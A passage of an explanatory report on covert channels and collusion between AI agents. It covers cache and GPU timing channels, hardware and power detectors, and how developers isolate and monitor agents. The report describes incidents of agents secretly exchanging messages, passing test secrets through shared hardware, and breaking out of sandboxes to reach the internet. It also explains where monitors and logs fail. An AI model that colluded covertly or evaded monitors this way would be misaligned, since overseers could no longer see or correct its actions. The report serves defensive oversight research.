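Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another account. They compared 250 response times collected this way with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

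The tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, one user's prompt could speed up the response to a user in another organization, or to any other user if the provider didn't group users into organizations. At OpenAI, this affected a model that converts text into numbers for comparison, but not the chat model tested.

The privacy risk was limited because the team could not reliably detect one additional word fragment in the cache, so it could not reconstruct a stranger's prompt word by word. Each attempt also put the guessed prompt into the cache, which spoiled repeated measurements. Agents cooperating to communicate through the cache would have an easier task, since they could agree in advance on what to look for. The audit did not build such a covert channel or measure how fast it could carry data.

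Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. Some stopped sharing the cache between organizations, and some updated their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected service before the paper appeared.

These changes protect one company from another, but they don't necessarily separate a company's own agents. At the time of the audit, Anthropic's tested model and OpenAI's chat model shared cached prompts within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated. Two agents using the same company account could therefore affect each other's response times. Separate caches for each user would prevent this, and so would separate organizations for groups of agents that must not communicate, but the service would then have to process the same long instructions again for each user or group. A provider could also delay responses to cached prompts until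 they were as slow as responses to new ones, which would still save computing time but wouldn't make the service faster for users.

A monitor has a better chance here than with the GPU channels because the log contains the prompts. Two agents that send the same unusual text would stand out, but agents in a team often begin with identical instructions, so a matching opening alone is weak evidence. The receiver must also be able to send prompts to the service and time the replies, but in a typical agent the control program does both and passes only the text of the replies to the model.

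### Which agents have the necessary access

All these channels except prompt caching and the power supply channel need a receiver that runs custom code on a GPU. An agent that edits files, browses the web or uses a command line on a machine without a GPU can't do that, since its tools don't run on the GPUs that compute its replies. But an agent that trains models or writes GPU software has this access as part of its job. An ordinary user account was enough in most of the experiments.

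Expertise is a weaker barrier than it used to be. *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, *PAGE404* and *Behind Bars* all come with published code. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used language models, mainly Claude, to speed up their programming, although the ideas and analysis were their own.

Sending usually requires less access than receiving. On the H100, starting GPU programs causes memory barriers, so an agent could send a signal with ordinary GPU software. On the GH200, even work on the main processor affected the timings that a GPU program measured.

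Gu and colleagues counted the word fragments in a small language model's answers from another MIG instance, with 97.4% accuracy. An agent that can only write text could therefore signal to a program on the same GPU by varying the length of its answers. The measurement worked when the model handled one request at a time. Large services process many requests together, which makes it much harder to tell whose answer has ended. The operator's log also records the length of each answer.

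An operator can therefore close most of these channels by letting agents run GPU code only if they need to. For agents that need to, giving each group a whole GPU is safer than giving it a MIG instance, but seven groups that could have shared one GPU will then need seven GPUs. Those GPUs must also have no NVLink between them, which in many AI servers means putting each group in a different server.

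## Detectors that look for hidden signals

An operator who lets agents share hardware leaves some channels open, because closing them all takes separate GPUs, servers and power supplies. The 1985 rules assumed that a system could at least record the use of such a channel. An operating system can record failed requests or changes to a file, but an ordinary server keeps no comparable record of one program slowing another down. Researchers have therefore designed other detectors, some inside the processor and some that observe a machine from outside through its radio or power signals.

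### Patterns of contention on a processor

In *CC-Hunter*, Chen and Venkataramani (2014) proposed adding circuits to a processor to count conflicts between programs. Two programs that use a timing channel must conflict repeatedly, however they encode their message. CC-Hunter therefore looks for the pattern of conflicts and ignores the message.

On the memory bus and the circuit for division, conflicts come in bursts. CC-Hunter divides time into short intervals, 40 microseconds for the bus, and counts the conflicts in each. Most intervals contain few or none, but a covert channel adds a distinct cluster of intervals with many. The detector then calculates

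L = (intervals in the busy cluster) / (all intervals with at least one conflict).

Chen and Venkataramani set the threshold for L at 0.5 because L was at least 0.9 for the covert channels they examined and below 0.5 for ordinary programs. The detector reports a possible channel only if the bursts also recur.

In a cache, the sender and receiver take turns displacing each other's data, so the conflicts form a repeating sequence. CC-Hunter compares this sequence with a shifted copy of itself:

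r(p) = Σ (Xᵢ − X̄)(Xᵢ₊ₚ − X̄) / Σ (Xᵢ − X̄)²

Xᵢ records which program displaced the other in conflict i, and X̄ is the average. A value near 1 means the sequence repeats after p conflicts. The cache channel in the main test reached 0.893.

Chen and Venkataramani tested the detector on a simulated four-core processor with at least three other programs running. They reported that they could detect all three channels at rates from 0.1 to 1,000 bits per second, but gave no percentage detection rate. At 0.1 bits per second, which is also the 1985 auditing threshold, the cache channel showed up clearly only after they shortened the period that the detector analyzed at once.

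None of the 128 pairs of standard test programs, chosen to conflict as much as possible, caused a false alarm. Two mail servers produced a cluster of bursts, but L stayed below 0.5. This result is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%.

The circuits would take up less than 0.01 square millimetres of a 263-square-millimetre chip. But a processor maker would have to add them, which could raise costs, according to *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019). Chen and Venkataramani expected many false alarms if detectors instead used the simple event counters in existing processors.

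CC-Hunter also monitors only two components at a time, and the administrator has to choose them. It does not cover network channels or software channels such as file locks, and it only detects patterns that recur over some time. It would miss contention inside a GPU because its circuits are in the main processor.

Its designers saw detection as a first step, after which the operator could restrict sharing or slow the channel down. This would avoid the overhead of partitioning when nothing suspicious is happening. *COTSknight*, by Yao, Fang and colleagues, later combined cache monitoring with partitioning. Work on detectors inside the chip continues with *ANTMAN* (2026), which is about attacks on the branch predictor of an open processor design.

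### Radio signals that reveal what a device is running

Programs spend much of their time in loops. If one pass through a loop takes T seconds, the processor's radio emissions have peaks at

f = f(clock) ± 1/T.

Extra instructions in the loop make T longer and move the peaks closer to the clock frequency. *EDDIE* (Nazari et al., 2017) uses this effect to detect malware without installing anything on the device. It records normal runs to learn which peaks belong to each part of the program, then raises an alarm if later peaks match none of the loops the program could be executing at that point.

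Nazari and colleagues tested EDDIE on a real internet-connected device and in a simulator. They reported that it accurately detected inserted activity lasting a few milliseconds, and even a few instructions added to an existing loop.

The method was much weaker in less favourable conditions. *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) compared an improved detector with versions that worked like EDDIE. On the board with the weakest signal, and with the threshold set to give no false alarms, EDDIE's approach detected 80% of attacks from 50 centimetres away and 55% from one metre. The team also trained a detector on one board and used it on 30 boards of the same model. Without a correction for small differences in clock speed, it raised false alarms almost constantly on 13 of them.

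During a 24-hour test, detection without the correction dropped sharply for several hours as the building's thermostat changed the room temperature, although the clock had shifted by less than one part in a million.

REMOTE corrects for these effects. In most tests, it detected more than 99.9% of attacks, with false alarms below 0.1%. The devices tested included a syringe pump and a soldering iron controller. On a robotic arm, it detected more than 98.2% of attacks, with false alarms below 0.2%, across 1,000 normal and 1,000 modified runs. Most of the other tests used 25 of each.

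This research was part of Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS), a programme launched in 2015 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It cost $36 million, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016). According to DARPA's *LADS* page, the aim was a separate device that could identify which function or even which instruction a machine was executing from its radio emissions, sound, power use or heat. The programme, now complete, focused on small embedded devices, which have little capacity for security software.

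One LADS project, CAMELIA, included the REMOTE method and was tested at distances from 0.3 to 183 metres. *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own final report, states that the project met or exceeded all of DARPA's targets.

All these detectors need a recording of what the device normally does. This is reasonable for a syringe pump, which runs the same program for years, but an AI agent writes new programs as it works. When Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tested REMOTE, they also assumed that the device had only one legitimate application. They thought they could extend the method to several but expected this to take considerable effort.

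### Checking AI workloads by their power use

The work of a GPU that trains or runs models is more repetitive, and several papers in 2026 tried to identify this work from power use. The papers were written with international agreements on AI in mind, under which an inspector might need to check what a data centre is computing without trusting its operator.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The main sign of training is a brief dip in power when the program updates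 the model.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes an approach closer to EDDIE's. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the detector learns only from recordings of that work, so it needs no examples of anything forbidden. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

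A power meter for a whole site would be simpler to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on simulated data-centre power that detected at least 96% of training runs nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two meter readings a second.

These are early results. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argued that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gave false-alarm rates. The later papers report some false-alarm rates, but only from one type of GPU and a simulation.

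| Detector | What it observes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Hunter | Conflicts in a simulated processor | All three channels tested | None in 128 program pairs |
| EDDIE's approach | Radio from the weakest board, at 1 m | 55% | None, by choice of threshold |
| REMOTE | Radio from embedded devices | Over 99.9% in most tests | Under 0.1% in most tests |
| Check of declared work | Current to one GPU | 188 of 188 training episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
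| Site power meter | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of training runs | 1% |

Of these, only CC-Hunter looks for communication. The power detectors identify broad kinds of work, so they may catch an unauthorized training run but probably not a message between two agents doing permitted work. They might be more useful for checking that a machine is idle when no agent should be using it.

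### Noise and privileged software

In his 2024 survey of air-gap research, Guri raised two objections to detection. Sensors that look for unusual radio, sound, heat or vibration cause many false alarms, because other computers and screens nearby also produce such signals. Malware with high privileges can bypass a detector that runs on the monitored machine.

The objection about privileges does not apply to an outside sensor. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues pointed out that their monitor is a separate system, so an attacker who takes over the device does not also take over the monitor. Angelos Keromytis, who ran LADS, told Bloomberg that there was "no way for the malware to directly reach through air" to the monitoring device.

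This objection is also weaker for AI agents than for the malware in Guri's survey. An agent confined to a virtual machine normally has no control over the host, so the operator can run a detector there. CC-Hunter needs this kind of arrangement because it assumes that the operating system is trustworthy.

Moving the sensor outside doesn't reduce noise and may increase it. An antenna in a rack receives signals from every server around it, and the thermostat test showed that even a small disturbance can matter. A probe on a GPU's own cable should pick up less from neighbouring servers. But it measures the total current, which still varies with legitimate work, and it can't separate two programs on the same GPU.

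Shielding conflicts with this kind of monitoring too. A metal enclosure that keeps a server's radio signals from its neighbours also keeps them from the operator's antenna, unless the antenna is inside.

### How a small error rate becomes many alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it applies to every check. As an illustration, suppose that an operator checks 10,000 pairs of machines once an hour. The expected number of false alarms is

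10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240 a day.

If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, the operator needs 60 hours of staff time a day.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common covert channels are. If a fraction q of the checks involve a real channel, the detector catches a fraction d of those, and its false-alarm rate is f, the share is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

Suppose one of the 10,000 pairs communicates all day and the detector catches it in 99% of checks. The operator gets about 264 alarms a day, of which about 24, or 9%, are real. If the pair communicates during only one of the hourly checks, about one alarm in 240 is real.

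Published error rates could lead to far more alarms than this. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1.6 hours to one in two weeks. Even at one in two weeks, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 700 false alarms a day.

If false alarms were independent, requiring a second alarm an hour later would cut them from 240 a day to about one every four days in the illustration. But false alarms often have a lasting cause. A board whose clock runs slightly fast will set off an uncorrected detector again in the next hour, and so will a workload that resembles a covert channel. The operator can also reduce the number of pairs by checking only agents that share hardware and must not communicate.

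### What an alarm can support

An alarm gives investigators a time and a machine to examine. A monitor that reads agents' commands can then check what the two suspected agents were running, and the operator can move one of them to other hardware to see whether the pattern that triggered the alarm stops. Even an error-prone detector is therefore useful if there are few enough alarms to investigate.

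Detectors may also deter violations. A company that has signed an agreement has a reputation to lose, so even a moderate chance of being caught could influence its behavior. It's less clear whether a detector would deter an AI agent, which may not know about it or may not weigh the risk as a person would.

A lack of alarms can't prove that two agents aren't communicating. The detector may not cover the channel they use, and a prearranged one-bit signal may be over before any pattern forms. The detector may also be faulty without anyone noticing.

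Kimpson demonstrated such a fault. His method uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. In one test, the first set contained only text generation, but the second also included recordings of an idle GPU. The idle recordings looked abnormal, which pushed the threshold up. The detector then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

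Kimpson exposed the problem by giving both versions recordings of known training. The working version flagged all of them, and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. An operator could similarly send a harmless test signal between two machines occasionally to see whether the detector reports it. A successful test would confirm that the detector can recognize that signal, but not that it would recognize a different one.

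## How AI developers isolate and watch their agents

The main public benchmark for the security of AI data centres is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from RAND, a US research organization. It examines how a developer could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Later standards for AI data centres build on the report, and some of its defences also apply to agents that signal to each other, though it was not written for that purpose.

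### Five levels of protection against theft

The security firm Irregular counts 38 distinct attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its summary of a report that its chief executive co-wrote. In the report, Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each attack. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a site should withstand.

| Level | Attacker that the site should withstand |
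|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in a routine operation |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation |

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups attacks that exploit physical leaks, such as side channels and TEMPEST attacks, with wiretaps and digital access to air-gapped networks. It also lists planting portable devices, which could serve as the receivers that most air-gap experiments needed.

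For SL5, Nevo and colleagues called for completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A rate limit works for weights because the files are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model over a link that carries a million bits per second takes about three months. The same link can send a 256-bit key in a quarter of a millisecond, so the limit does almost nothing to stop short messages.

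*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements. The first version has 43 controls, written as an addition to NIST's general catalogue, and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. Plans for SL5 sites borrow from the construction rules for US intelligence facilities, including radio shielding and power conditioning against emanations. They also divide sites into red and black areas, much as the TEMPEST rules divide equipment.

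RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind AI systems, which a person can give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. This is closer to the problem of covert channels, because even a slow leak is enough to reveal the know-how. At one bit per second, a 500-word explanation of a training method would take just under seven hours to send.

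These documents are mainly about attackers who want to take something out of the site. SL3 covers insiders, but an insider who steals weights still has to get them past the boundary, where the operator can look for them. As with the TEMPEST rules, a site could fully meet the standard and still leave a channel between two agents inside it.

### OpenAI's measures after July 2026

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2024 plan to protect model weights included a proposal that AI systems be able to run offline. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation by staff of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

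OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response as of August. OpenAI first paused all work that let its strongest models run code or use internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. Code written by a model must now run in a stronger sandbox. New network controls are meant to prevent a break-in at one program or supporting service from being enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent access rights and invested in using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

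The company also expanded its monitoring. It had focused on the work it considered most dangerous, so it did not monitor every run with tools. The new system covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For the stronger Astra models, it covers every use with tools.

Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at each token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before people respond: the detectors, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

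Looking at an agent's whole sequence of actions matters because an agent can work for days, and each step may look harmless on its own. In July, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Reviewing in stages saves computing power and reduces false alarms, but it also misses more harmful cases. Suppose two stages each flag 1% of harmless cases and 90% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Both stages would flag only 0.01% of harmless cases, but also only 81% of harmful ones.

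For hardware channels, the detectors inside the model may be the most useful part. A covert channel keeps the message out of the log, but the agent still has to plan the transmission and usually write code for it. The designers of the VAX kernel had no comparable view inside the sender. The detectors can help only if they respond to such planning. Developers also have to be careful about penalizing a model in training every time a detector responds, because the model may learn to plan in ways that the detector misses. In the same post, OpenAI discusses how to avoid encouraging such evasion.

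### Thirty minutes to resolve an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work.

The rule favours stopping, which makes sense when an agent may be trying to escape. But the two periods can add up to an hour, so the time limit is better suited to stopping a long attack than a short message. In an hour, the 2017 cache channel on Amazon's cloud could carry 163 megabytes. Even a channel at the 1985 auditing threshold could carry 360 bits, enough for a 256-bit key.

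OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, though this varies a lot by type of work. The estimate doesn't include the delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August.

### Offline environments and the links that remain

The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*.

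In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced a stricter arrangement in which such training runs offline. Models now search and browse stored copies of web pages. This also makes it harder for agents to communicate, because two agents with live access could leave messages for each other on any website that accepts posts. But many agents may share the service that supplies the stored pages. If its response times depend on what other agents have requested, those times could carry a signal, as with prompt caching.

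*OpenAI造了个“假互联网”*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes several layers of isolation around each task. A container limits the files and processes that a program can reach. The Stack explains that a flaw in the kernel that containers share with the host could expose the whole machine. OpenAI therefore puts the container inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Outside the server, a firewall and access rules limit what an agent could contact even if it took over the server. A monitoring system looks for unauthorized activity, and researchers can pause a run. As in the cloud, these layers leave timing channels open.

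OpenAI can't disconnect the site completely because it needs outside links to collect performance figures, record logs and check identities. Some of the remaining openings therefore exist for monitoring. OpenAI tested the outer layers separately by giving agents full control of a server in a copy of the environment. In one test, an agent reached the internet through a metrics service that the firewall allowed it to contact.

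OpenAI also reported in October that test agents in separate virtual machines had passed test secrets to each other through shared hardware.

According to Constantin, OpenAI sent fixes to the open-source projects whose software had let, or might let, agents escape from virtual machines, including gVisor and the Linux kernel. It added monitoring for the hidden channels. This difference makes sense because timing channels come from the hardware and are much harder to fix than a hole in a sandbox. The Orange Book similarly advised developers to audit channels that were impractical to close.

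OpenAI said that its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens and some of the company's strongest models. But OpenAI was testing its own defences with its own models, and it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

### How other developers compare

On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced an offline rule for training. The companies also review agents' actions at different times. During Anthropic's Fermat run, a classifier checked each command before it ran, whereas the alerts that OpenAI described in August can come after an action. Later review can consider more context, but it also gives an agent time to act.

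*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its training in August. But Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into real systems during security evaluations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. All of those incidents involved tests by Irregular, which specializes in AI security, so even specialists find containment difficult.

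Offline isolation is also impractical for much of an agent's ordinary work. An agent that handles email or repairs a live website needs outside connections, so its operator must rely more on monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxes for research and close monitoring for models used inside the company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The long-term goal is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case that covered covert channels would probably resemble the list of channels and maximum rates that developers had to prepare under the 1985 rules.

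### Shared services and unread records

In the October tests, agents were asked to look for ways to communicate, so the results are evidence of what the agents can do. The July exchange is also evidence of what agents may do without being asked. Those agents communicated through a shared software service, so they needed no hardware channel.

Shared services therefore need the same scrutiny as shared chips. Kemmerer's table of shared resources works for both. For a service, the table should list everything the service stores or reports, even file names, error messages and usage counts.

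Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* recommends separate stored data, credentials and task information for agents that should work independently. An operator could give each group of agents its own copy of a service, but the copies would also need separate underlying storage. The extra storage and maintenance should usually cost less than giving each group its own GPUs.

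When agents have to share a service, the operator can record how they use it. But a record helps only if someone recognizes what it shows. Investigators could reconstruct much of the July exchange from the traces its messages left. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had already communicated through the same service in May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) also describes an exchange that went on for months before the July incident.

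A monitor that reviews each agent separately can easily miss such an exchange. One transcript may show an agent storing a file and another may show a different agent fetching it, and both actions can be routine. Comparing every pair of agents doesn't work well either, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. A more practical method is to sort the service's log by item and look for items that one agent wrote and another read. Security Affairs advises keeping such logs outside any system the agents can change.

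## What this means for oversight that depends on complete logs

An operator who oversees a team of agents through their logs usually relies on two premises:

1. The log contains every message that the agents exchange.
2. The monitor reviews every message in the log.

Even if a log contained every message between agents, an operator couldn't conclude that the monitor would notice any coordination between them. A monitor can review a message without understanding it, and agents can coordinate without exchanging any messages. Covert channels also make it doubtful that any log contains every message.

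### Known, recorded and understood

An operator who calls a log complete could mean that the operator knows every channel between the agents, that the log records what passes through each one, or that the monitor understands the records. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Researchers have known for years that virtual machines can signal through a shared cache, but an ordinary server doesn't record those signals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated over a route that nobody had intended as a channel, but investigators could reconstruct much of the exchange from the traces the agents left. A monitor may also fail to understand a message with a hidden second meaning, even when the message is logged and the channel is known.

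Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows every channel | A systematic search, such as Kemmerer's table of shared resources, or a mathematical proof | Anything missing from the description of the system |
| The log records every channel | Test messages over each known channel, or a second, independent record | Channels that nobody tested |
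| The monitor understands the records | Trials in which researchers plant collusion and count how often the monitor finds it | Codes unlike the planted ones |

An experiment can refute the claim that the operator knows every channel by finding a new one that works, but even a hundred failed attempts can't establish the claim, because the team may have missed something. A proof is stronger evidence, but the proof for time protection doesn't cover the path to memory or the chip's temperature.

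It's easier to check whether the log records the known channels. The operator can send harmless test messages and look for them in the log. For hardware channels, physical detectors may show that two programs are interfering with each other, but not what message is passing between them.

Monitors that only read messages have done badly in tests of understanding. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on blackjack games in which one agent counts cards and signals to a teammate through ordinary table talk. Language models that read the table talk couldn't tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the type of code, and an operator would rarely have such examples. When given examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. According to Oxford Engineering's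 *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour. The problem may be growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute in December that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

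### What a limit of 0.1 bits per second allows

An operator who can't record a channel can still try to limit it. Suppose an analysis guarantees that two agents can exchange at most 0.1 bits per second, which is the auditing threshold of 1985. During an eight-hour task, the most that can pass between them is

0.1 × 8 × 3,600 = 2,880 bits,

or 360 bytes. That is about 60 words of plain English, or eleven 256-bit keys. A 100-gigabyte file would take about 250,000 years, so the limit protects large files very well. But a prearranged signal to start takes only ten seconds. If the agents share a list of 1,024 plans, one agent can tell the other which plan to follow in 100 seconds.

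The guarantee has to cover the total for the task, not just the long-run average, which is the concern behind Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion. It also has to cover all channels between the two agents combined. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can collect 360 bytes from each one, or 90,000 bytes from 250 tasks. Deleting the notes prevents this but makes the agent less useful.

To keep the total below one bit per task, the operator would have to cut the rate to about 0.000035 bits per second. Even the slowest of the three channels measured on Amazon's cloud in 2009, which used the hard disk, was 14 times faster.

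Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the number of bits doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Lampson's leaky service was an ordinary program, with no particular tendency to leak the most damaging part of a customer's data. An agent can identify that part, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the receiving agent independently arrives at the same question, the sender only has to send the answer, which may be a single bit.

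According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to send.
- The two parties share too little knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The capacity that remains is smaller than the uncertainty (entropy) of the most harmful fact.

The condition on capacity can be extremely strict. By the formula for H(p), a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, but only 0.011 bits if it is true of one person in a thousand. A budget of 2,880 bits is far too large in both cases.

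Schroeder de Witt offers an argument here, not an experiment, and it depends on both agents settling on the same fact without discussing it. It also doesn't apply equally to every secret. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits still work when the harm is spread over many bits, as with stolen model weights.

### Coordination without messages

Even a limit of zero bits would not stop agents from coordinating. Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred attempts, but people do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points.

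Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If m_j of n players choose option j out of m options, the coordination score is

m × Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen players agree. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement gives m.

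When the players had to coordinate, people averaged 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions, Llama models 2.24 and Qwen models 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, which depended more on local culture, people did better than a mixed group of models. The most relevant result for oversight is that Llama models still tended to choose the same options when players simply picked one and had no reason to match anyone. In that version, they scored 2.02 on the Amsterdam questions, while people scored 1.12, little better than chance.

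Groups of models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups, and teams of agents are often copies of one model. But some of the agreement was shallow. Giving one model more time to reason didn't help it coordinate, and it often chose whichever option came first. An operator could probably reduce this kind of agreement by giving each agent the options in a different order.

Similar behaviour also appears in more realistic decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value explained, and compared what was left. The remaining behaviour was correlated between models, and more strongly so between more capable ones. If the remaining behaviour of N agents has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their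 average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N, the number of agents. In this experiment, even an unlimited number of models would have left about half the variance of a single model.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of having the same provider, which seems to conflict with the finding about model families. But they compared only 21 pairs of models, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

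Correlated behaviour weakens oversight in which agents check each other's work. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, even though neither agent has sent the other anything.

Agents can also learn to coordinate by reacting to each other's visible actions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Companies sometimes do the same, and economists call it tacit collusion. A message log would be empty in such a case, but overseers could still examine the prices.

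### Detecting collusion from behaviour and internal states

Some researchers therefore look for collusion in how agents respond to messages, or in the models' internal activity. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, simulated a market with three sellers and three buyers. In some versions, two sellers shared a code carried by the wording of their messages. The test takes a prompt that the receiving seller got during the run, rewords the other seller's message within it without changing the meaning, and replays the prompt several times. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model with the same role but without the private instructions. Rewording should make little difference to the outsider, but it should change the receiving seller's behaviour if the wording contained a code.

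For each listener, the change in behaviour is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that choose action a before and after the rewording. The score is D for the partner minus D for the outsider, with a correction for random variation.

Denamganaï ran ten markets under each of five conditions, two of which included a private code. The score was 0.59 with the code alone. When the sender also stated an intention openly, the score was 0.48 if the intention agreed with the code and 0.53 if it did not. The three conditions without a code scored between −0.10 and −0.01.

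A monitor that read only the sending seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A second monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten markets where no sellers colluded.

The separation is clear, but all the agents ran on one model and didn't know about the test. The test also misses codes carried by a message's meaning, and collusion that comes only from shared incentives. A hardware channel has no message to reword, but the receiver's measurements normally reach the model as tool output, so an operator could try altering that output instead. Denamganaï did not test this.

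Rose and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They combined the scores of all the agents in a group and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random colluding case higher than a random honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the blackjack game, which the probes had not seen in training, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00. The probes generalized only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. In one set of such cases, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

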